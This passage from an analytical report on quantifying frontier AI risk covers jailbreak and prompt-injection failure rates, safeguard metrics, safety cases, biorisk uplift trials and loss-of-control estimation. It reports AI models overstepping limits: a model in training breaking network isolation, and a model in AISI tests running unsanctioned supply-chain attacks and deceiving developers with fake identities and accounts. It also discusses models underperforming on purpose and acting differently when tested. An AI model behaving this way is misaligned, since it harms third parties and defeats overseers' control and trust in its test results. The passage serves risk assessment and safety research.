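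Bands can also make agreement easier. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, assessors who estimate 2% and 6% can both choose it without arguing about a difference that neither can justify. But if the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 20%, a single tenfold band is too precise, and the assessor should report several.

The loss of precision matters most when someone has to compare a risk with a limit or judge a safeguard. If the limit is 3%, a risk in the 1% to 10% band could be above or below it. A safeguard that reduced a risk from 9% to 2% would leave it in the same band, while one that reduced it from 1.1% to 0.9% would move it to a lower band. A company that wanted to report a lower band could therefore choose the second safeguard, even though the first reduces risk far more.

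Multiplying bands increases the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities in the formula lies between 10% and 100%, the result could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. An assessor who chooses one tenfold band for the result has added information that was not in the inputs.

A Hoover Institution essay criticises qualitative risk analysis for not allowing rational comparison of risks and not dealing systematically with the links between risk factors. Numerical bands largely solve the first problem, since "one in 100 to one in ten" means the same for a cyberattack as for an accident. They do not solve the second, so if two hazards both depend on attackers stealing the model, assessors have to notice the link and allow for it themselves.

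### How the methods compare

The scenario method resembles a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites the cyber models of Murray and colleagues as an example of such networks in use. In the simplest case, an attack is a chain of yes/no variables, each of which depends on the one before. If an attacker who fails at one step cannot reach the next, a chain of ten steps needs only ten probabilities. The Berkeley proposal differs mainly in allowing many more links, including some between attackers and defences.

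| | Scenario method | Larger Bayesian network | Order-of-magnitude bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A baseline and expert estimates for each risk factor | Probabilities for every combination of linked states | Rough likelihood and severity for each scenario |
| Coverage | Selected attacks | In the near term, a few narrow questions | Many hazards across the whole system |
| Updating | Analysts use a new benchmark score or repeat the estimates | New evidence changes all the linked probabilities | Assessors revise the affected scenarios |
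| Main result | A spread of yearly losses | The probability of each outcome | A risk level for each group of aspects |

The Berkeley team argues that networks have an advantage over Monte Carlo simulation when data are scarce, because simulation typically needs established historical records. This is not a strong argument, because Murray and colleagues ran their simulations on expert estimates. Networks need estimates too, often more of them. But they add a way to represent links between factors, which Jackson and colleagues say most current models assume don't exist. Five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45, so analysts with little data can realistically include only the most important links.

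Bands have the clearest advantage in coverage, although Murray and colleagues warn that the aspect survey may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor could still use the survey to check whether a set of detailed models had left out something important, such as harm caused by an AI model's own mistakes.

Bayesian networks are the easiest of the three methods to update when a change affects a variable they already contain. An analyst can enter a new test result and recalculate in seconds. But if AI agents begin attacking without human direction, a network that assumes human attackers needs new variables and arrows, and all three methods need fresh judgement. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally wanted important events, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to trigger reviews in addition to any scheduled ones. Wisakanto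 and colleagues make these reviews easier by having assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, so that later readers can find any that no longer hold.

The best method for judging whether a risk exceeds a limit depends partly on how close the risk is to that limit. If the limit is one in 1,000 and even a cautious assessor puts the risk between one in 100 and one in ten, a band is enough to show that the risk is too high. A more detailed estimate is worth the effort when the risk may lie on either side of the limit. The scenario method suits a limit on yearly losses from a familiar crime such as ransomware, for which some past data exist. A larger Bayesian network is more useful when the answer depends on how several factors combine, or when new evidence arrives often.

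Incomplete coverage makes it easier to show that a risk is too high than to show that it is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they model only part of the danger. If the risk from ransomware alone exceeds the limit for all cyber risk, adding the missing scenarios cannot lower the total. But when the modelled attacks fall below the limit, the company still has to show that the omitted attacks would not push the total above it.

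## How is the effect of safeguards measured?

A developer that wants to keep a model's risk below a limit must know how much harm its safeguards prevent. A key control indicator (KCI) should therefore help the developer estimate residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Campos and colleagues also want the KCI to summarise the combined effect of several safeguards in one number, so that a developer can work out how much protection it needs before choosing safeguards.

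A filter measured to block 90% of dangerous requests may prevent less than 90% of the damage. Suppose a model without safeguards would cause $10 million of expected damage a year. If damage falls in proportion to requests, the filter leaves $1 million. But if the 10% of requests that get through come from skilled groups responsible for half the damage, it leaves $5 million.

### Containment, deployment and assurance

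Campos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safeguard, each with its own KCIs. Containment restricts access to the model itself, mostly through information security, and confines AI agents that might escape their operators' control. Deployment measures limit what users can do with a model, for example by using filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and checking customers' identities. Assurance processes provide positive evidence of safety.

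Containment is hard to measure on a continuous scale, so Campos and colleagues accept security levels instead, provided that outside auditors check them. RAND has five such levels, each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker on its scale from OC1 to OC5. The levels are ordinal, so level 4 is safer than level 3, but the numbers don't measure how much safer.

To use a security level in a risk estimate, analysts need the chance that each kind of attacker will try to steal the model and succeed. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance per year of stealing it and a foreign state has an independent 20% chance, so the chance of at least one theft is 28%. An upgrade that cut the criminals' chance to 1% and left the state's unchanged would lower the total to about 21%, a reduction of about a quarter. The upgrade might prevent a larger share of the expected harm if criminals would do more damage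 with the model than the state would.

The effect of deployment measures is easier to quantify. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring it by a score on a jailbreak benchmark before release, or by the number of jailbroken interactions per month afterwards. The monthly count reflects real use, but it includes only the jailbreaks that the developer detects, so it would also fall if monitoring got worse.

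One example of an assurance measure is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given standard. This measure is continuous, but it would be very hard to convert into a probability of harm, because even if researchers could reverse engineer 95% of the components, dangerous behaviour might depend on the rest.

### Reading a failure rate

The most common continuous indicator is the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Anthropic used 10,000 jailbreak prompts to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which check prompts and answers for restricted content. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

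An attacker can try more than once, however. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁰ = 59%

Without the classifiers, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts. With them, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer in 20 attempts falls by about 40%, far less than the 95% reduction measured for single prompts. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. The 20-attempt estimate assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, since some requests may fail however often someone repeats them and an attacker may learn from each refusal.

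iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how well models resisted prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI model processes, in tests by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, Gemini's figure would rise to about 21% within 150 attacks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so a short test could overstate their effectiveness.

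A large fall in the failure rate can also have more than one cause. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test of whether attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which they might use to train another model without the same safeguards. The attackers' average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Since both the model and the safeguards changed, the comparison does not show how much the safeguards contributed. A single attack method could also succeed much more often than the 0.2% average.

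### Measuring the attacker's costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, using their own terms. FAR.AI, the research non-profit behind the leaderboard, instead ran the same attacks against four companies' models and measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity.

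*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost for those models above $14,200. It calls its standard a floor because a model that passes may still be insecure, while failing shows that publicly documented techniques can defeat a model's safeguards.

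An amateur operation on RAND's scale of attackers has up to $1,000, enough to cover the search on either of the weaker models, so the fivefold difference between $58 and $278 might have little effect on risk. A cost above $14,200 could stop many amateurs but would do little to deter a criminal group with $1 million. An amateur might need to spend more than FAR.AI, which had expert staff and its own software, or might spend nothing if someone else had published a working jailbreak.

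Finding no universal jailbreak leaves some uncertainty too. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model. If these were a random sample of the attacks that criminals would try, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about one in 500. Even a rate that low matters, because an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can reuse it until the developer notices.

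### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Once someone has found a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

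Assessors give a jailbreak between zero and three points on each of four components:

| Component | Category | Zero points | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on what existing models or tools offer | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
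| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs continual guidance from a highly skilled person | A novice can automate an attack task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The assessors then add the scores from the two categories to reach a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, the rating stays at the lowest level, even if the jailbreak is public and easy to use. The developer should still deal with it, but through its normal policies and security procedures.

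Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026. It also adds the scores for four components, and it stops scoring as soon as a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain. Output that is often wrong lowers this score, because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the parts that work. Assessors may not lower the final level below the one given by the total, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. Tom's Hardware notes the resemblance between the two scales but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

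Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would score zero, because security scanners already detect it.

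A moving baseline suits a developer deciding what to fix first, since blocking help that is freely available elsewhere prevents little harm. It is less suited to tracking total risk, because it can hide what the Forum calls "risk creep". If several companies' models could all be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help, each jailbreak might score zero because the others existed. Analysts who measure uplift against a world with little or no AI therefore cannot use these scores directly.

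### Why the total is not a probability

The points on each component are ordinal, like RAND's security levels, so a total has no fixed relationship to expected harm. Suppose each extra point for capability gain multiplied the expected harm by ten, while each extra point for ease of discovery only doubled it. A jailbreak with three points for gain and one for discovery would then have 25 times the expected harm of one with the scores reversed, even though both have the same total.

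Adding the component scores would work if each point on any component multiplied the risk by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one below. But the size of each step would have to come from data or expert estimates, and even then the totals would only show how dangerous one jailbreak is relative to another. A jailbreak ten times as dangerous as another could still cause $10,000 or $10 billion of expected damage a year, depending on who used it and against whom.

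The ratings also apply only to jailbreaks that someone has already found. A company with no known critical jailbreaks might have excellent safeguards, or it might have done little testing. To estimate residual risk, it also needs to know how likely attackers are to find jailbreaks that its own testers missed, and how long each would stay in use.

### From red-team results to residual risk

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a more direct calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A hypothetical developer asks a red team to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer enters this estimate into an uplift model, which predicts how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage and how much risk remains. The developer then uses the result as evidence in its safety case.

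For instance, suppose 100 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack, and its help raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add one expected attack a year. If testers need 50 hours to get past the safeguards and experts think 80 of the 100 people would give up before then, the other 20 would add 0.2 expected attacks a year. This residual risk is 80% lower than the risk without safeguards.

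If someone then publishes a method that takes an hour, and 90 people are willing to spend that long, the residual risk rises to 0.9 attacks a year. The developer can recalculate the risk as soon as it learns of the change, which is an advantage over a single pre-release test. The weakest input is probably the number of people who give up. Red-teamers can measure their own hours, but because they are paid to continue, those hours don't show how long a criminal would persist.

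A safety case also has to account for the possibility that its argument is wrong. Suppose a company's tolerance is a 1% risk a year. Its safety case concludes that the risk is 0.5%, but if the argument has a serious flaw, the risk is really 10%. With 90% confidence in the argument, the company should estimate the risk at:

(0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.45%

This exceeds the tolerance, even though the company is fairly sure the true risk is only half the permitted level. The company would need about 95% confidence in the argument to stay within 1%. If the argument depends on ten claims whose errors are independent, the company would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. To reach 99% confidence in the argument, it would need about 99.9% in each.

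Testing alone can rarely justify very high confidence in a safeguard. To conclude with 99.9% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, a developer would need about 6,900 independent, representative tests with no failures. Those tests would support only that one claim, and the developer would still have to show that real attackers would use methods similar to the ones tested.

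The claims in a real safety case often depend on one another. Ten claims held with 99% confidence each give about 90% confidence overall if they are independent, but 99% if they would all be wrong in the same circumstances. Developers can also strengthen a case by adding a separate argument for the same conclusion, which can still support it if a claim in the first argument is wrong.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a cyber misuse safety case. They found it difficult to assign numbers but thought that trying could improve the argument. That seems a reasonable use for the numbers at present, since a claim that nobody will put at 99% is an obvious one to gather more evidence for.

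Developers acknowledge that their safety cases are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also admits that it will be hard to make this documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

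### How OpenAI assesses combined layers

OpenAI's account of its risk management in November 2026 describes four layers of protection and how their roles change as a model gains more access. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxing, which restricts what the model can reach. Once employees or customers use the model, alignment and system-level controls become more important. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements.

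"Sufficient" is a verbal standard, and to set a numerical one OpenAI would have to estimate how often the layers fail together. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, only one action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness common to all three layers, about 20 times as many get through. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each could still miss 10% overall.

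OpenAI partly addresses this by testing its containment system as a whole. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Such tests can find shared weaknesses that separate tests would miss. However, if the models were willing and able to underperform, a lack of successful escapes would be weaker evidence that the containment works.

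In *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on OpenAI's account, the Chinese technology site IT之家 writes that OpenAI's "Control Room" system can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of receiving a stop command. This response time is a measurable control indicator, and a developer could set a limit on it. Its effect on risk depends on how long it takes someone to notice a problem and give the command. If that takes an hour, cutting the 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference.

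The same report describes a failure on 20 September, when a model in training got past network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company could begin to estimate a failure rate from a record of such failures and of how long its models had run under the same controls. An estimate based on one known failure would be very uncertain, and each major change to the controls would make the earlier record less relevant.

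## How have biological risk and loss of control been estimated?

Researchers have estimated biological risk mainly by asking experts how likely an epidemic is and how much particular AI capabilities would raise that likelihood. A large laboratory trial has also measured how much language models help beginners. Estimates are much less developed for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. Anthropic rates this kind of risk in words, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models misbehave in simulations, but neither estimates expected harm.

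### What experts expect

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so analysts have no past rate to start from. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then reconsidered their answers under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates:

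| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The institute calls the first figure a baseline, but unlike the baseline in the cyber models, it includes the effect of any AI progress the experts expected by 2028.

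The safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% almost to the original 0.3%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. A developer could not attribute the whole reduction to its own filters, because the experts assumed protection against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private, and a law making DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. If one company published the weights of an equally capable model, the second condition would not be met.

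Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. When asked to imagine this ability in early 2026, participants who expected it later may also have imagined that AI was advancing faster in every other way. Their higher estimate of 1.5% a year would then reflect much more than one test result, so o3's result alone does not show that the yearly risk had risen to 1.5%.

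Later forecasts support this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 forecasters taken after o3's result. The median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the forecasters disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

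### From an uplift result to an epidemic

A forecaster who answers 1.5% does not have to show how the number arose. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead builds a risk model for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and releases it. The model has six parameters:

- how many people there are of a given type
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
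- what share of those would avoid being caught or otherwise stopped
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to start an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that a future trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus. In this scenario, AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists considers satisfactory. The table shows his main assumptions. The last column gives the product of his central values for each group, including a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic.

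| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus: now → with AI | Yearly risk of an epidemic: now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The totals are 0.16% and 1.13%, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti obtained by simulation. His tables label the third parameter as the share of people who would be stopped, but his results follow only if it is the share who would not be stopped.

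Most of the present risk in this model comes from biologists, who are few but already skilled, while most of the risk with AI comes from graduates. The hypothetical trial would measure only the graduates' ability. Raising that ability from 1% to 11%, with nothing else changed, would bring the total risk to about 0.47% and account for roughly a third of the modelled increase. The rest depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that twice as many non-biologists would attempt an attack once they were more likely to succeed. He calls such interactions hard to measure, and no laboratory trial could measure the effect on willingness to attack.

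Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. The 2,000 and 14,000 are apparently medians from his simulations, since multiplying the present risk of 0.15% by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, nearly twice his 2,000. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such an AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition doesn't include a probability, so the increase in risk from 0.15% to 1.05% is more useful for setting a risk threshold.

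Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the new AI and 0.6% with it. All 11 had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning, so their estimates are weaker support than independent ones would be. Their answers still differed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The group's uncertainty also grew with each stage of the model, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

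John Halstead and Righetti took the same approach to computer worms in their report for GovAI. They supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits that spread through widely used software without users clicking on anything. In a small pilot survey, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under this assumption. Median expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The respondents still disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most, so agreeing on an estimate would not have been enough to decide what a developer should do.

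### A trial with 153 beginners

Righetti's calculation starts from a hypothetical uplift result, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that represent parts of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

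The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people less likely to succeed. With so few successes, the trial also had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

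Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI made beginners 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They estimated the chance of any benefit at about 86%.

The models' help with written questions did not carry over fully to the laboratory. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that required them to analyse DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. These results are evidence against treating a high score on a biology benchmark as a direct measure of uplift. They also complicate the conclusion of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey,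 2025) that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, because a beginner may struggle to follow even accurate guidance.

### Putting the trial into a risk model

The simplest way to use the trial in Righetti's model is to multiply the success rates of beginners (the graduates and others without a biology doctorate) by 1.42. The total yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. The ends of the interval around 1.42 would give 0.15% and 0.23%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in risk to an increase of about two fifths. The effect is small because biologists, whom the trial did not study, account for most of the current risk.

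This calculation applies the ratio once, to all the laboratory work. Applying it to each of three separate steps would turn 1.42 into 2.9 and the upper limit of 2.62 into 18, which would exaggerate the evidence. Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Some steps also have little room for improvement, since beginners cannot become 2.62 times as likely to complete a task that 55% of them already complete.

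The conclusion also depends on whether the analyst transfers a ratio or a difference. Righetti's threshold is an increase of ten percentage points, from 1% to 11%, or elevenfold. The trial makes an elevenfold effect look very unlikely. But before the Bayesian analysis, the interval for its main outcome included ratios up to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, an increase of more than ten points. An analyst would therefore conclude from ratios alone that the models of 2025 were far below the threshold, but could not quite exclude a threshold-sized difference using only the main outcome.

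Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how much such a trial should matter. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. After seeing them, 26 of the 65 forecasters who took part again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters evidently thought that a beginner's laboratory skill was only one of several factors in an outbreak.

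They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median risk estimate, to 0.7%. Righetti's model also doubles the risk when the chance of success is multiplied by five for everyone except the biologists. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results aren't independent, because Righetti helped design the risk model, the earlier survey and the trial. The forecasters' definition also covers accidental releases, which his model leaves out.

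None of these figures describes the AI of late 2026. The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available during the final weeks. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users may have become better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models or for models connected to specialised tools. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so its success rates do not measure how many people could complete a whole project alone. A developer assessing a new model could start from the 2025 interval but would need new evidence before claiming that 2.62 was still an upper limit.

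### Why loss of control has no baseline

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, an analyst can at least imagine the same attackers without AI and ask how much AI helps them. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system is the attacker, so the baseline risk without AI is zero by definition. An expert therefore cannot express the risk from a new model as a multiple of the baseline.

Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to loss of control, because these scenarios also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyber risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, research on catastrophic AI risk in general is still mostly qualitative and has few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

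An analyst could compare a new model with the previous one instead. This shows whether the risk is rising, but it is open to "risk creep", since it treats the earlier model's risk as normal. Another possible comparison is with human employees who have the same access, since some of them also steal data or sabotage systems. The safest course is probably to estimate the absolute risk and compare it with a fixed tolerance. That requires numbers for each part of the scenario:

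expected harm per year = tasks per year × chance of an opportunity × chance that the model acts on it × chance that it succeeds × harm per success

In the cyber models, the number of attackers and attempts reflected how many criminals wanted to carry out an attack. Here the second and third terms represent motive, though the model need not have desires like a person's. A risk estimate requires only how often the model takes the harmful action when it can, which researchers call its propensity.

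A capability test covers only the fourth term. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had told the models to do this, so the result shows that they could carry out such an attack, but not how often they would start one unprompted. No security staff monitored the network, and the models' safeguards were off.

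Opportunity depends largely on the people who run a model. In an earlier AISI exercise with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Without the connection, the model would have had the same propensity but no way to reach outside systems. A developer can therefore lower the risk by restricting access, even if it cannot change how the model behaves.

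### Verbal ratings and measured propensities

Anthropic describes its overall judgement of alignment risk in words. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The change indicates that Anthropic considered the second model riskier, but the increase could be 10% or tenfold.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI measured how often the model carried out supply-chain attacks in a simulated security test. In such an attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. These attacks were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security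 reviews.

GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* points out that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. The result is weak evidence because the sample was small.

Ambiguous instructions may explain some of Astra's behaviour, but they cannot explain every case. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, sometimes after reasoning that the action was out of scope.

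The 29.2% also combines propensity with ability, because it counts completed attacks. If two models started attacks equally often, the better hacker would have the higher rate. AISI found more unsanctioned attack activity of several kinds from Astra than from the earlier models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Counting attempts and successes separately would let an analyst enter each in the right place in the formula.

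OpenAI got the opposite result in its own simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two findings can both be correct, because a model might behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a security test that rewards finding a way into a system. Propensity therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and a developer that quoted only one of these results would give a misleading impression.

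Anthropic's rating is an overall judgement with no numerical scale. AISI's rate is numerical, but it covers only one action under one set of conditions. Readers cannot use the two to rank Opus 5.5 against Astra, because AISI's figures come from a test of OpenAI's models alone.

### Turning a rate into a risk

To use AISI's result in a risk estimate, an analyst would first need to know how often real users create similar situations. Suppose customers give a model one million agent tasks a year and one in 1,000 offers the same temptation and access as the test. The rest of an invented estimate might look like this:

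| Step | Astra's rate | Sol's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a real opportunity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks without safeguards, at the rate in the test | 292 | 63 |
| Attacks that get past safeguards, if these stop 99% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Attacks that succeed against real targets, if half do | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected yearly loss, at $2 million per success | $2.9 million | $0.6 million |

The model's behaviour accounts for a difference of about 4.6 times. Both losses would be ten times as large if safeguards stopped 90% of attacks instead of 99%, or if one task in 100 offered an opportunity. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers for the test, so the result can't be used to estimate the third row. Developers could use records of real use to estimate how often opportunities arise, and could repeat the test with safeguards on to estimate their effect.

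The comparison also assumes that both models face the same number of opportunities. Customers will probably give a more capable model longer tasks and wider access, so the actual gap could be larger than the test suggests.

An analyst would then have to check whether the model behaves the same way outside the simulation. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since a model that notices signs of a test may act differently. It might attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, or behave well because it expects someone to be watching, so the simulated rate could be too high or too low. Comparing that rate with confirmed violations per thousand similar tasks in real use would help, provided monitoring caught most of them.

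Deliberate concealment is harder to correct for. Murray and colleagues warn that hidden underperformance in tests could cause every risk model that relies on those tests to underestimate the danger. In a loss-of-control estimate, the tendency that makes a model dangerous may also distort its test results. Suppose developers think there is a 2% chance that a model would pursue harmful aims, and that such a model would hide them in nine tests out of ten. If a harmless model always passes, a clean result on one test lowers the estimate only from 2% to 1.8%.

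A propensity measured under fixed conditions can serve as a key risk indicator even without a complete estimate. A rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, like a sharp rise in a benchmark score, is a reason to investigate before release. OpenAI has already used this kind of evidence. Eastern Eye reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

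The final term, harm per success, is the least suited to this approach. Most unsanctioned actions might cost a few million dollars or nothing, while a system that escaped and kept copying itself could do irreversible damage. Averaging the two would require a probability for the second outcome, which a test of supply-chain attacks does not measure. Analysts would need a separate risk model for the severe case that includes steps such as obtaining computing power and avoiding shutdown, along with tests of how often a model attempts each step.

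## How far can the estimates be trusted?

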